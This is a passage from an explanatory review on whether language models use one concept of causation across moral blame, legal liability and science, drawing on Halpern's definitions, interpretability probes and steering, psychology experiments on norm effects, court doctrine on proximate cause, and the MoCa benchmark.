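# Do language models share one causal concept across moral blame, legal liability and science?

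## What it would mean for a model to have one concept of cause

A large language model learns from very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. People now ask these models about almost anything, including what caused what. People use the word "cause" when they assign moral blame, decide legal liability and do science. Someone says that a careless driver caused a crash, a court finds that a company's negligence caused an injury, and an epidemiologist reports that smoking causes lung cancer. It is an open question whether a model uses one representation of causation in all three settings or several unrelated ones.

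Whether a model uses one representation of cause or several affects how much we can infer from testing it on one kind of question. If it uses one, a flaw in its answers about medicine will probably also appear in its answers about law. If it uses several, good performance on one kind of question is weak evidence about the others.

### One river, three questions

Two plants discharge solvent into the same river. Plant A discharges 100 kilograms with a permit, and Plant B discharges 60 kilograms without one. It takes 120 kilograms to kill the fish, and the fish die. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) uses the same quantities, without the permits, to try out a mathematical definition of causation.

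People make a moral judgment when they decide who is to blame for the dead fish. A court decides who is liable, meaning legally responsible for the damage, and a biologist works out what killed the fish. All three judgments concern actual causation, which is causation in a particular case, such as these discharges killing these fish. Biologists also study general causation, which holds between kinds of event. For example, they ask whether this solvent kills fish at all.

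Scientists mostly make general causal claims, while courts and accusers make claims about particular events, so a difference between general and actual causation can look like a difference between domains. If a model handled "solvent kills fish" differently from "plant B is to blame for killing these fish", the reason might be that the first claim is general and the second is particular, not that the second is moral. A fair comparison would use the same fish deaths in every domain.

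The oldest tool for such cases is the but-for test, which an act passes if the outcome would not have occurred without it. Without plant A the river holds 60 kilograms and the fish live. Without plant B it holds 100 and they also live, so both discharges pass. This structure is conjunctive, meaning that the outcome needs both events. If 50 kilograms were enough to kill the fish, either discharge would kill them by itself, and the structure would be disjunctive. The test fails here because removing either plant alone would not save the fish, so neither discharge passes, although something plainly killed them. If *a* and *b* are 1 when plants A and B discharge and 0 when they do not, and *f* is 1 when the fish die and 0 when they live, the conjunctive case is *f* = min(*a*, *b*) and the disjunctive case is *f* = max(*a*, *b*).

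If the threshold is 80 kilograms, only plant A's discharge is enough on its own, so only A passes the but-for test. Halpern notes, however, that the law would typically still count plant B as a contributing cause.

Halpern's own definition repairs the test by letting one hold some facts at their actual values before asking the but-for question, and by letting a combination of events be the cause. With a threshold of 50, neither discharge is then a cause alone, but the two together are. Earlier versions of the definition let one imagine the other plant idle, which makes each discharge a cause by itself. Everyone in this dispute agrees about the amounts and about what would have happened if either plant had stayed shut, and disagrees only about which events to call causes.

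### Three views of what a model might do

On the single-concept view, a model uses the same internal representation of causation for blame, liability and science. Once it has classified plant B's discharge as a cause of the deaths, it uses that result in every answer. The answers differ only in what else they depend on, such as what the managers knew or what the statute requires.

On the separate-concepts view, the model uses different representations in each domain, linked only by the word "cause". The way it identifies a culprit would be unrelated to the way it explains why fish died, just as the meanings of "bank" in "river bank" and "savings bank" are unrelated.

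The shared-core view holds that the model represents causal structure once and then adjusts its answer to the domain, for example to account for broken rules or legal doctrine. Causal structure here means the facts Halpern's disputants agree on: who discharged what, how much it takes to cause the harm, and what would have happened otherwise.

On the single-concept view, the three domains share the judgment "B was a cause." On the shared-core view, the model could start from the same representation of the river in each domain and still reach different causal verdicts, as rival definitions of cause do at 50 kilograms.

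### Why the answers alone cannot decide

Suppose a model answers that plant B is to blame, that both plants are liable, and that 160 kilograms of solvent killed the fish. The answers differ, but all three may be correct, because blame and liability depend on more than causation.

Chockler and Halpern formalized part of this gap in *Responsibility and blame* (2004). They defined an agent's degree of responsibility as 1/(*n* + 1), where *n* is the smallest number of other facts that must change for the outcome to depend on the agent's act. With a threshold of 120, the deaths already depend on each plant, so *n* is 0 and each has responsibility 1. With a threshold of 50, the deaths would depend on each plant only if the other were idle, so *n* is 1 and each has responsibility 1/2. They also cite a legal principle under which a defendant's responsibility does not shrink because another wrongdoer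 contributed. A model could therefore call each plant in the second case half responsible and fully liable without contradicting itself.

Degree of blame also takes into account what the agent believed. It is the expected degree of responsibility across the situations the agent thought possible. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) illustrates it with a firing squad of ten in which one marksman has live bullets and none of them knows which. Only that marksman causes the death and has responsibility 1, but each of the ten has blame 1/10. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) points out that a marksman who wrongly believes he has the live bullet has blame 1, relative to his own beliefs, and responsibility 0. In the river example, a manager of plant A who thought there was a one-in-ten chance that other discharges would bring the total up to 120 has blame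 0.1 for an outcome that depended entirely on plant A.

Existing tests also tend to ask the moral and causal questions about different stories. *MoCa* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared models' answers with people's on 144 stories about whether someone caused an outcome and 62 about whether an act was morally permissible. One of the causal stories has the same structure as the river case: a merry-go-round horse can hold only one child, Suzy is on it, Billy climbs on against the rules, and the horse breaks. A model's score on each set shows how closely its answers match people's, but not whether its moral answers draw on its causal ones, because no story was used for both questions.

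Matching answers are no easier to interpret. If the model names both plants every time, it may have inferred that the deaths depended on each discharge. It may instead have learned from three separate bodies of text that polluters share blame, that they share liability and that pollution adds up, or it may simply list every party in the story. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) illustrates the general point with a driver, Maha, who brings her children home from school by a route she has never driven. She may have used a map, tried every road, or followed a habit of turning right that happens to lead to the school. Her arrival doesn't show which she did, and a failure to arrive wouldn't show that she had no map, since the map might be wrong or the road closed.

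Behavioural tests can still rule out some explanations. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review of how several sciences use the word "representation", gives the example of frogs that strike at cardboard cutouts with the general shape and movement of worms. These frogs must rely on features that the cutouts share with real worms. Similarly, if a model's answers about the river never change as the threshold moves from 120 to 80 to 50, the model is not using the threshold. If they change correctly in all three domains, a fixed list of stock replies becomes a poor explanation. However, separate-concepts and shared-core models could both pass that test, so telling them apart requires examining their internals.

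### Looking inside: tools and predictions

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a long list of numbers for each token, called the token's hidden state. Everything the model does with the text passes through these hidden states.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read some property from a model's hidden states. To look for but-for dependence, they would collect hidden states from many stories, label each story by whether the outcome depended on the act, and fit weights so that a weighted sum of each hidden state's values separates the two groups. The weights define a direction in the space of hidden states. To test probe transfer, researchers train a probe on one kind of material, such as questions of blame, and check whether it works on another,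 such as questions in biology.

Steering pushes a model's hidden state *h* along a chosen direction *w* to test whether the answer changes. The new state is *h* + α*w*, where α sets the strength of the push. Any push may disturb the model, so researchers also push in random directions for comparison. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) steered one model along a direction that separates correct from incorrect answers. The error rate differed by 9.1 percentage points between the strongest pushes each way, compared with 0.8 points for random directions.

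Activation patching copies a hidden state from a model's run on one prompt into its run on another to see what changes. One could run the river story with a threshold of 120 and again with 50, asking each time whether the fish would have lived without plant B, and then copy a state from one run into the other. If the answer switches, the copied state held something the model uses to answer. Copying a state from a prompt about liability into a prompt about biology would test whether the model can use the same state in both domains.

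The three views predict different results from these tests.

| View | Answers | Probe transfer between domains | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-concept | The causal verdict on the same facts is the same in every domain; the permit changes it everywhere or nowhere | High, for causal structure and for the verdict | A direction found in one domain moves the causal verdict in the others about equally |
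| Separate-concepts | Verdicts can come apart even when only the causal structure changes | Near chance | A direction works in its own domain and elsewhere does little more than a random one |
| Shared-core | A new threshold changes all three answers; the permit or a legal doctrine changes only some | High for causal structure, lower for the verdict | A direction for structure moves all three answers; a direction for broken rules moves only some |

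The predictions about answers apply only to the causal part of each answer, since even a model with a single concept should assign blame partly by what people knew. People's causal ratings respond to broken rules, so a model that copies people may let the permit affect even its answer about what killed the fish. That result would fit both the single-concept view and a shared core with similar adjustments in each domain. The most telling comparison is between probes for causal structure and probes for the causal verdict. If probes for "the deaths depended on plant B" carry over from blame to biology but probes for "plant B was the cause" do not, that would favor the shared-core view over the single-concept view.

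### Readable information and used information

A successful probe shows that a property can be read from the hidden states, but not necessarily that the model represents the property and uses it. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, warns that the implications of a probe's success are "less obvious" than researchers often assume.

*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) notes that tree rings carry information about a tree's age even if no system uses them to keep track of it. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, borrows an example in which neurons differ slightly in colour and their shades happen to line up with some set of things in the world. An observer could use the shades to identify those things, but the brain could not, because nothing in it responds to the colour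 of a neuron.

The philosopher Yetman proposes four conditions that are together sufficient for a state to represent a feature. First, the state must carry information about the feature, so that knowing the state reduces uncertainty about the feature. Second, the system must be able to exploit that information. Third, exploiting it must enable robust behaviour related to the feature, meaning behaviour that survives small changes in circumstances. Fourth, the state must help cause that behaviour. A probe can test for the information and, if it is simple enough, give good evidence that the rest of the model could exploit it. Only an intervention such as steering or patching directly tests whether the state helps cause the behaviour.

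Others add that a state counts as a representation only if it can be wrong. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies this requirement to a small network that judges whether pairs of items match. If an internal state registers two different faces as the same, and the network then outputs the wrong label, that state helps explain the error. Yetman rejects the requirement, partly because a map that gets only the highways right can serve a driver who uses only highways. In the river case, the requirement is useful whether or not it belongs in a definition of representation. If a model wrongly answers that the fish would have died without plant B, and an internal state wrongly encodes the threshold as 50, that would be good evidence that the model uses that state to answer.

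Baker and colleagues stress that a state can carry relevant information in an easily usable format and still have no effect on behaviour, in which case it fails the causal test. A probe can also detect a different property from the one its makers intended. Yetman reports that Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes to tell true statements from false ones using a model's hidden states. The probes did well at first, but some fell below chance on negated versions of the statements. A probe for causation could go wrong in the same way. If the unpermitted plant is always the cause in the training stories, the probe may learn to detect a missing permit, and it would then transfer well to any domain whose stories mention permits. The remedy is to vary the permit and the threshold independently.

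It is just as easy to read too much into a failed transfer. Cho and colleagues trained a probe for correct answers on one set of questions and tried it on three others, where it scored between 0.39 and 0.66 (0.5 is chance). Yet a new probe trained on each set did find a signal there. When the researchers trained a probe on several sets together and tested it on one they had left out, scores rose to between 0.73 and 0.91 for models of a billion parameters or more. The original probe had learned a direction too specific to the questions it was trained on. A near-chance transfer from blame to biology would therefore not establish that a model has separate concepts of cause. Researchers would have to train a probe on two of the three domains and test it on the third before treating a failure as evidence.

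Partial transfer is also common. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) describes probes that tell grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in one language and sometimes work in another. In each of the five models tested, some probes worked across languages, though fewer than worked within one. The paper presents this as evidence that models can develop an encoding of grammaticality that is general across languages. That is a fair reading of what the hidden states contain, but it doesn't establish whether the models use the shared encoding.

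Steering comes closer to showing that a model uses a representation, but it can also mislead. Yetman points out that steering may change nothing because the model computes the same thing twice, much as a house struck by lightning during a kitchen fire would have burned without the lightning. One state may also carry several kinds of information. A direction that raises "yes" answers to "Did plant B cause the deaths?" might do so by making the model more agreeable. It would then seem to carry over from blame to biology for reasons unrelated to causation. Researchers could detect this by using questions for which a stronger causal judgment calls for the answer "no".

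Testing what can be read from a model and testing what the model uses can also give conflicting results. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Ito and colleagues, 2026) studied how models represent membership in larger categories, such as Paris being part of France, across five domains: places, people, organisations, living things and research topics. For each domain, the researchers learned directions that they could use to read the larger category and to steer the model into naming a different one. In Llama 3.1 8B, directions learned in one domain often let them read the right category in another, but steering with those directions worked far less well there and almost never succeeded for some pairs of domains. The parts of the hidden state that drove the answers were largely specific to each domain, although their internal arrangement was similar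 across domains.

A result like that for causation would not exactly fit any row of the table, because the probes would suggest a common representation while the steering would suggest separate ones. The single-concept view is about what the model uses, so the steering result should count for more, and it would be evidence against that view. But the separate-concepts view would not be quite right either, because the domains would share a layout as well as a word.

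## How people and courts decide what caused a harm

When people judge what caused a harm, they consider whether someone broke a rule, as well as what happened and what would have happened otherwise. Psychologists call this the norm effect, the tendency to rate an event as more of a cause, or sometimes less of one, because it broke a rule or was unusual. In the river case, plant B's missing permit could have this effect. Researchers often score a language model's causal answers by how closely they match people's, so the meaning of a good score depends on what people are doing when they answer.

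### The motion detector

In *Causal superseding*, Kominsky, Phillips and colleagues (2015) studied how one person's rule-breaking affects the causal role that people give to someone else. In their story, a boss tells Suzy to be in a certain room at nine in the morning. Depending on the version, the boss tells Billy either to be there at nine too or to stay away. Both arrive at nine, and a motion detector goes off. In the conjunctive version the detector responds only to more than one person, and in the disjunctive version one person is enough. This structure, in which two independent causes share one effect, is called a collider.

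In *Normality and actual causal strength*, Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017) tested how breaking a rule affects whether people see the rule-breaker as a cause. Each participant read one version of one of four similar stories, in which Billy might ignore a signal, break company policy or steal from a friend. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that Billy caused the outcome, and the researchers analysed 426 sets of answers. When the outcome required both people's actions, Billy's average rating was 5.61 if he broke a rule and 3.37 if he did not, an increase called abnormal inflation. When either person's action was enough, his average rating was 3.25 if he broke a rule and 4.18 if he did not, a decrease called abnormal deflation. Both effects appeared in all four stories, but inflation was smaller in the only story with a good outcome, a car starting.

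Unusual events have similar effects even when nobody does anything wrong. In a second experiment with 370 participants, Icard and colleagues replaced the broken rules with improbable events. Ratings of the improbable event rose from 4.58 to 5.58 when the outcome needed both events but fell from 4.67 to 3.89 when either one was enough.

How normal one event is can also affect how much people see another event as a cause. In a board game that Icard and colleagues describe, Alex wins only if a coin lands heads and two dice total more than a set number. Alex flips heads, rolls a 12 and wins. People saw the coin flip as less of a cause of the win when Alex had needed more than 11 than when he had needed more than 2, although the coin landed heads both times. This effect, called supersession, disappeared when either heads or a high enough roll was sufficient to win.

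Deflation is harder to find than inflation. Nie and colleagues tested models on a set of stories that included all four versions of the motion-detector story. *Causal Stories*, the online collection of that material, gives yes-or-no answers from 25 people for each version. With the two-person detector, 80% said that Billy caused it to go off when the boss had told him to stay away, and 24% said so when the boss had told him to come. With the one-person detector, the figures were 84% and 60%, so more people called Billy a cause when he broke the rule, the opposite of deflation. A sample of 25 is too small to overturn an experiment with hundreds of participants, but a model scored against these answers would score lower for showing the deflation that Icard and colleagues found.

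### A measure built from imagined alternatives

Icard and colleagues explain both effects with a simple procedure. To judge whether Billy caused the alarm, a person imagines a morning on which he either comes or stays away. If the person imagines him staying away, they check necessity, which is whether the detector would have stayed silent. If they imagine him coming, they check sufficiency, which is whether the detector would still have gone off if other things had been a little different. Causal strength is the share of these checks that succeed over many repetitions.

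Let *p* be the chance of imagining that Billy comes and *q* the chance of imagining that Suzy comes. Then

strength = (1 − *p*) × necessity + *p* × sufficiency.

In the conjunctive case, the detector never goes off without Billy, so necessity is 1. With Billy there, it goes off only if Suzy comes too, so sufficiency is *q*, and strength is (1 − *p*) + *pq*. In the disjunctive case, Suzy actually came and would have set off the detector without Billy, so necessity is 0. Billy's arrival is always enough, so sufficiency is 1 and strength is *p*.

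Norms affect strength by changing *p* and *q*. Icard and colleagues assume that people more readily imagine what usually happens and what ought to happen, so an order to stay away makes them less likely to imagine Billy coming. If *p* falls from 0.8 to 0.2 while *q* stays at 0.8, strength rises from 0.84 to 0.96 in the conjunctive case and falls from 0.8 to 0.2 in the disjunctive case. The table also shows the results when Suzy breaks a rule too, so that *q* is 0.2.

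| Detector and Suzy's orders | Strength for Billy if allowed (*p* = 0.8) | Strength for Billy if forbidden (*p* = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Two people needed, Suzy allowed (*q* = 0.8) | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| Two people needed, Suzy forbidden (*q* = 0.2) | 0.36 | 0.84 |
| One person enough, Suzy allowed or forbidden | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The first two rows also show supersession, because Billy's strength is lower when Suzy breaks a rule. The formula in the last row does not contain *q*, so supersession disappears when one person is enough.

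The measure predicts the directions of these effects better than their sizes. For a given fall in *p*, deflation equals the whole fall and inflation equals the fall multiplied by 1 − *q*, so inflation should never exceed deflation. Yet in the experiment on broken rules, inflation was 2.24 points and deflation was 0.93. Icard and colleagues present their predictions as qualitative, and equal steps in strength need not correspond to equal steps on a rating scale. People may also raise any rule-breaker's rating out of blame, which would increase inflation and reduce deflation.

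A sharper test came from a prediction that nobody had in mind when the measure was designed. In the table, breaking the rule raises Billy's strength by 0.12 if Suzy behaves properly and by 0.48 if she does not. The difference between the two increases is the change in *p* times the change in *q*, so whenever the measure predicts both inflation and supersession, it must also predict this interaction between them. Gill, Kominsky and colleagues (2022) tested this prediction in *An interaction effect of norm violations on causal judgment*, with 1,000 participants and five conjunctive stories. In one story, Sam and Brook take a library's last two copies of a new book. Depending on the version, one, both or neither of them slips a copy into a bag because of unpaid late fees. Sam's misconduct raised his causal rating by 2.75 points when Brook also misbehaved and by 2.30 when Brook did not. In a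 second experiment, which had 3,000 participants and used malfunctioning things, such as a wire touching a battery when it is not supposed to, the increases were 1.55 and 0.98.

These results rule out the idea that people divide a fixed amount of causation among the parties. If they did, any increase in Sam's rating from his misconduct would be matched by an equal decrease in Brook's. But misconduct raises the offender's rating most when the other person has also misbehaved, and that is when it lowers the other person's rating least. Gill and colleagues also compared two other mathematical models based on imagined alternatives. Both can produce the interaction, but only under extra assumptions, for example that people imagine Sam's permitted act less readily than Brook's.

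The interaction may not hold for every kind of norm or every way of asking. Gill and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which participants saw urns of coloured balls and judged what caused a win, and found no interaction. This may be because the experiment involved probabilities instead of rules, or because participants saw quantities instead of reading a story. In some earlier studies of causal inference, rules affected people's answers when the information came as a story but not when it came as numbers. Questions about blame usually come as stories and questions about science often come as data, so a model that copied people could answer the two differently because of the format alone.

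### Why would a broken rule matter?

Psychologists and philosophers agree that the norm effect exists but disagree about what produces it. Icard and colleagues' measure belongs to a family of theories based on counterfactual relevance. On these theories, a broken rule makes people think about what would have happened if everyone had followed the rules, and this leads them to a genuine causal judgment. Norms are then an ordinary input to causal thinking, alongside the facts about who did what.

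According to a rival theory, the effect is a bias driven by blame. The psychologist Mark Alicke argued that people who disapprove of someone want to blame that person, and exaggerate the person's causal role to justify the blame. On this account, the concept of cause is purely descriptive and people sometimes misapply it. In one of his experiments, participants judged a driver who had an accident while speeding home to hide either an anniversary present or a vial of cocaine. They rated the driver with the cocaine as more of a cause of the accident.

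Other researchers attribute the effect to what the question means. If "Did Billy cause the alarm?" means roughly "Is Billy responsible for the alarm?", then people are right to count his disobedience. The philosopher Justin Sytsma and his colleagues hold that responsibility is part of what "cause" ordinarily means when people apply it to agents. The psychologists Jana Samland and Michael Waldmann hold that the word is ambiguous, and that people use it in some conversations to ask what brought something about and in others to ask who is accountable for it.

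One way to test these theories is to use objects, which cannot be blamed. In *Norms Affect Prospective Causal Judgments*, Henne, O'Neill and colleagues (2021) showed 275 people videos in which two balls collide near a paddle and one rolls towards a goal. Before each video, participants learned either that the balls were not supposed to collide or that the paddle was not supposed to do what it did. The video stopped before the ball reached the goal, and participants chose what would cause it to get there. They chose the rule-breaking event more often, although no agent had acted and no harm had occurred. In a later experiment, varying how much the objects seemed like agents did not change the size of the effect. Together with the battery results of Gill and colleagues, this is good evidence that blame cannot be the whole explanation, although some critics say that people see intention even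 in moving shapes.

Theories based on blame also have trouble explaining deflation. As Icard and colleagues point out, Billy behaves worse when he ignores his orders, so a desire to blame him should raise his causal rating regardless of what it takes to trigger the detector. But his rating fell in their disjunctive stories. The same problem arises for the view that "cause" means "is responsible for", unless people also consider disobedient Billy less responsible than obedient Billy when Suzy would have set off the alarm anyway.

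The norm effect also extends beyond judgments of causation. *The Pervasive Impact of Ignorance* (Kirfel and Phillips, 2022) notes that people judge someone who breaks a norm as acting more intentionally and as less happy than someone who does the same thing without breaking one. If one process is behind all these judgments, the norm effect would be evidence of how people think about alternatives or misconduct in general, more than of their concept of cause.

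### Rules that have nothing to do with the harm

Suppose that plant B has no permit only because a clerk lost a form, or that its permit is valid but its managers have painted the fence the wrong colour. Neither violation has anything to do with the harm to the fish. If such violations still raised people's causal ratings, it would be hard to argue that people were correctly tracing responsibility for the harm. *Causation, Foreseeability, and Norms* (Güver and Kneer, 2023) tested rules of this kind in three experiments with 1,162 participants in total.

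In the first experiment, 195 people read about Mark, who is smoking at a music festival. Lauren, who runs the stage effects, launches coloured powder over the crowd. Neither knows that the powder can burn. It ignites when it reaches Mark's cigarette and injures several people. One version mentions no rule. In the others, Mark smokes despite a ban, attends in his underwear despite a ban on going topless, or declines the organisers' request to wear a green cap for a world record attempt. Each participant read one version and rated Mark's causal role, what he knew and wanted, and how much he was to blame.

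In the second experiment, 287 people read the same story, each seeing the version without a rule next to one of the others. Güver and Kneer expected the comparison to make participants notice that the rule was the only difference and reflect on whether it mattered.

The third experiment, with 680 people, tested whether people think a rule-breaker is careless and should have seen the accident coming. In the story, Mark is firing at an outdoor shooting range when a wild boar frightens Lauren, who is hiking nearby, and she tumbles down a hill into the path of his bullet. Depending on the version, Mark breaks no rule, uses the range when it is closed, does not wear the required gloves and glasses, or sneaks in crisps and a soft drink. Some participants judged how foreseeable an accident was before they learned that one had happened, and others judged it afterwards.

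The table shows how much each kind of rule changed people's answers, compared with the version without a rule. The figures are Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of answers. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. *Causation, Norms, and Cognitive Bias* (Güver and Kneer, 2025) gives the complete figures for these experiments and adds others.

| Rule that Mark breaks | Festival: causal rating, one version read | Festival: causal rating, two versions compared | Shooting range: causal rating | Shooting range: foreseeability, judged before the accident |
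|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant to the harm | 1.01 | 0.70 | 1.67 | 0.50 |
| Sensible but irrelevant | 0.63 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.14 |
| Silly | 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.57 | 0.11 |

People who read a single version rated Mark as more of a cause of the injuries if he had refused to wear a green cap. They did not think that he knew the injuries would happen or wanted them to. At the shooting range, the irrelevant and silly rules raised his causal rating without making the accident reliably more foreseeable. When participants could compare two festival stories, the effect of the irrelevant rules nearly disappeared, so most people apparently do not consider such rules a reason to call Mark more of a cause.

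This pattern fits the bias theory best. It counts against the view that people correctly apply a concept of responsibility, because not wearing a cap doesn't make anyone more responsible for a fire. It also challenges theories of counterfactual relevance, because if Mark had worn the cap, he would still have been smoking and the powder would still have burned. That argument is weaker for the rule about protective gear, since one way to obey it was not to shoot at all. The pattern is still compatible with the ambiguity theory, since people could take the question to be about accountability and then answer it unreasonably.

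*Causation, Norms, and Cognitive Bias* adds a story about rubbish bags that catch fire. Mark ties his bags without the special sailor's knot that his building requires. The knot rule raised his causal rating by 0.89 among people who read one version of the story and by a statistically insignificant 0.13 among people who compared two. Across the festival and rubbish-bag stories, the rule no longer had a significant effect on causal ratings once Güver and Kneer took ratings of blame into account. They interpret this as blame distorting causal judgment. The statistics alone cannot establish that blame came first, because participants rated causation before blame and some other reaction to Mark could have raised both ratings.

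The smoking ban, a relevant rule, still had a sizeable effect when participants saw both festival stories, and only about a third of them gave Mark the same causal rating in each. Güver and Kneer accept that this remaining effect might not be a bias. It could persist like a visual illusion, as they suggest, or it could equally reflect a considered view that breaking a relevant rule makes someone more of a cause. More than one process may also be involved. Counterfactual thinking could produce deflation and the effect with balls, while blame produces the effect of the green cap.

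### Causation in court

Courts usually decide similar questions in two steps. They first apply the but-for test. If an act passes, they ask whether it was also a proximate cause, meaning that it was connected closely enough to the harm for liability.

The but-for test is too strict in disjunctive cases, such as when two fires merge and either alone could have burned down the house. Some courts therefore ask instead whether each fire was a substantial factor in the harm. The test also counts far too many people as causes. If a car runs a red light and hits another that had a green light, the crash depended on both drivers and on everyone who built the cars. The requirement of proximate cause rules out liability for most of these people.

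Foreseeability is one of the main limits. *Causation, Norms, and Cognitive Bias* explains that the law generally holds people liable only for harms they could reasonably have foreseen, and that a judge or jury should assess this from the defendant's position before the event. A broken rule counts only if it has the right connection to the harm. If regulators refused plant B a permit because the river could not take more solvent, the dead fish are the kind of harm the refusal was meant to prevent. If plant B had merely filed its form late, the missing permit would have little bearing on whether its discharge was a proximate cause.

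Other people's conduct can also come between an act and a harm. *Causal Supersession*, by Kominsky, Phillips and colleagues, begins with Carter v. Towne, an American case from 1870. A man sold gunpowder to a child, whose mother and aunt then put it where they knew the child could reach it. The child found it and was hurt. The sale passes the but-for test, but the court held that it was not the proximate cause, because the gunpowder had been in the family's possession in the meantime. The decision resembles supersession in experiments, where people rate one person's act as less of a cause when someone else has done wrong.

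Legal scholars have long disputed whether this resemblance is a coincidence. Many have argued that proximate cause has little to do with causation, and that judges use the term for policy decisions about who should pay. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré replied in *Causation in the Law* (1959) that courts draw on the same common-sense principles as everyone else. People separate causes from background conditions by looking for something abnormal or for a deliberate human act. For example, they say that a dropped match caused a fire, although the fire also needed oxygen. They may also trace a cause no further back than another person's deliberate act.

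In *Proximate Cause Explained*, Knobe and Shapiro (2021) argue that judges who decide proximate cause are applying the ordinary concept of cause, as Hart and Honoré thought. They draw on the psychology of the norm effect to argue that ordinary causal judgments already depend on norms, so we should expect judges' decisions to depend on them too. On this account, a court that considers who behaved wrongly is still judging causation. If so, people use much the same concept for blame and for liability, and a model that did the same would resemble them.

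*Causation and the Silly Norm Effect* (Güver and Kneer, 2022) draws on experiments with silly rules to argue that the law should not simply assume that its concept of cause matches the ordinary one. Criminal law often relies on the everyday meaning of its terms, and juries of ordinary people apply them. If a juror thinks that a defendant caused a fire partly because the defendant broke a silly rule about a green cap, the juror's judgment departs from the legal standard, even though both use the word "cause".

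A foreseeability test does not solve the problem, because jurors learn the outcome before they judge what a defendant should have expected. In *Causation, Norms, and Cognitive Bias*, 960 people read the rubbish-bag story and judged how foreseeable the injuries were. The irrelevant rule had almost no effect on the judgments of people who did not know about the fire (*d* = 0.03), but it did affect those of people who knew (*d* = 0.34). With hindsight, an irrelevant violation thus affected the result of a test meant to exclude such violations.

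In Burrage v. United States (2014), the US Supreme Court considered a drug dealer whose customer had died after taking heroin along with other drugs. The statute set a longer sentence if death "results from" the drug, but the evidence did not show that the man would have lived without the heroin. The court ruled that the phrase ordinarily implies but-for causation, so the longer sentence could not stand. In *Ordinary Causation*, Macleod (2019) tested whether people eligible for jury service use such phrases this way. They were often willing to use "results from" and "because of" for acts that fail the but-for test. Courts can still have good reasons to require but-for causation, but Macleod's findings suggest that they cannot assume ordinary speakers require it too. A language model's training text contains both usages, so its own use of these phrases may match that of the public, the courts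 or a mixture.

### The company that "cause" keeps

Researchers tell participants in experiments to think about causes, so the results may not show how people use the word "cause" unprompted. Linguists can study unprompted use by counting the words that appear near "cause" in large collections of text. Stubbs (1995) found in *Collocations and semantic profiles* that these are overwhelmingly words for unpleasant things, such as problems, damage, death and disease. People more often use "bring about" or "produce" than "cause" for good outcomes.

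In *Causal Attributions and Corpus Analysis*, Sytsma, Bluhm and colleagues (2019) connected such patterns to the dispute over norms. They combined close reading of examples with a method that represents each expression by the words that appear near it in a large body of text. They concluded that ordinary statements about causes are sensitive to norms and to whether the outcome is good or bad, and that they resemble statements about responsibility. They also found that philosophers write about causes differently from other people, which is some evidence that a specialised community can use the word "cause" in its own way, as scientists might.

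The frequent use of "cause" for bad outcomes is weak evidence by itself that the word carries a moral meaning. Medical writers often say that viruses cause disease without blaming the viruses, and people may ask about causes more often when something has gone wrong. The similarity between "caused" and "responsible for" is stronger evidence, but "responsible" also has a purely causal use, as when a faulty valve is responsible for a leak.

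This pattern matters for language models regardless of its origin, because they learn from text in which causes and harms appear together. A model could link the word "cause" with harm without representing who or what made a difference. A linear probe for causation could then detect bad outcomes instead, just as it could detect a missing permit, and still transfer well between blame, liability and medicine, because all three mostly concern harm. Researchers can check for this by including good outcomes, such as the car starting in Icard and colleagues' experiment, and harms that the suspected cause did not affect.

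### What it would mean for a model to resemble people

The theories of the norm effect have different implications for whether people have one concept of cause. If counterfactual relevance explains the effect, people could apply a single concept in every domain, with norms among its inputs. If blame distorts a descriptive judgment, people are closer to the shared-core view, because they work out the causal facts and then adjust the answer, sometimes wrongly. If "cause" is ambiguous between bringing something about and being answerable for it, people seem closer to the separate-concepts view. Sytsma's theory could fit either a single concept or separate ones, depending on whether scientists use the same norm-laden concept when they report that a solvent kills fish.

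The experiments do not settle this, partly because few were designed to. Most used short stories in English and participants recruited online in the United States. They compared broken rules with kept rules, and sometimes causal ratings with ratings of blame. They did not ask for a moral verdict, a legal verdict and a scientific explanation on the same set of facts. Even the studies with balls and batteries told people what the objects were supposed to do, and a biologist's report on the river would not include that kind of information.

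A model that exactly reproduced the human ratings of Billy could therefore have any of the three arrangements, because any of them might also be true of the people who gave the ratings. Cases in which the theories predict different answers are more informative. These are the case where Billy disobeys and one person is enough to set off the alarm, the green cap case, and questions about whether the alarm would have sounded without him, rather than questions that use the word "cause".

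## Do broken rules change what models call a cause?

Language models, like people, are usually more willing to call someone a cause if that person broke a rule. But some models differ from people on the most informative version of the motion-detector story, in which one person is enough to set off the alarm. Participants in Icard and colleagues' experiment rated the character Billy as less of a cause when he disobeyed than when he obeyed, while these models rate him as more of a cause when he disobeyed.

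The detailed evidence comes from models released by the end of 2023. No published study appears to have repeated the full experiment, which varies both the rule and the causal structure, on models from 2025 or 2026. Researchers have tested some newer models on overall agreement with people's causal judgments and on causal puzzles that involve no rules.

### How much each feature of a story matters

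The 144 causal stories in MoCa come from 20 psychology papers and the 62 moral stories from four. The moral stories are dilemmas, such as whether someone may kill a teenager who is about to set off a bomb. Nie and colleagues collected 25 yes-or-no answers to each story from people in the United States and Britain. They classed a story as ambiguous if between 40% and 60% of people said "yes", and otherwise as yes or no. They then counted how often a model's answer fell into the same class as people's. GPT-4 did best, matching people on 43.1% of the causal stories and 41.9% of the moral ones. Choosing among the three classes at random would score about 33%.

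A score like this doesn't reveal which features of a story affected the answers. Nie and colleagues therefore labelled each causal story by its features, including whether the structure was conjunctive or disjunctive, whether the event was normal, and whether the norm in the story was a rule or just what usually happens. For each feature they computed an average marginal component effect:

effect = average "yes" rate in stories with the feature − average "yes" rate in stories without it.

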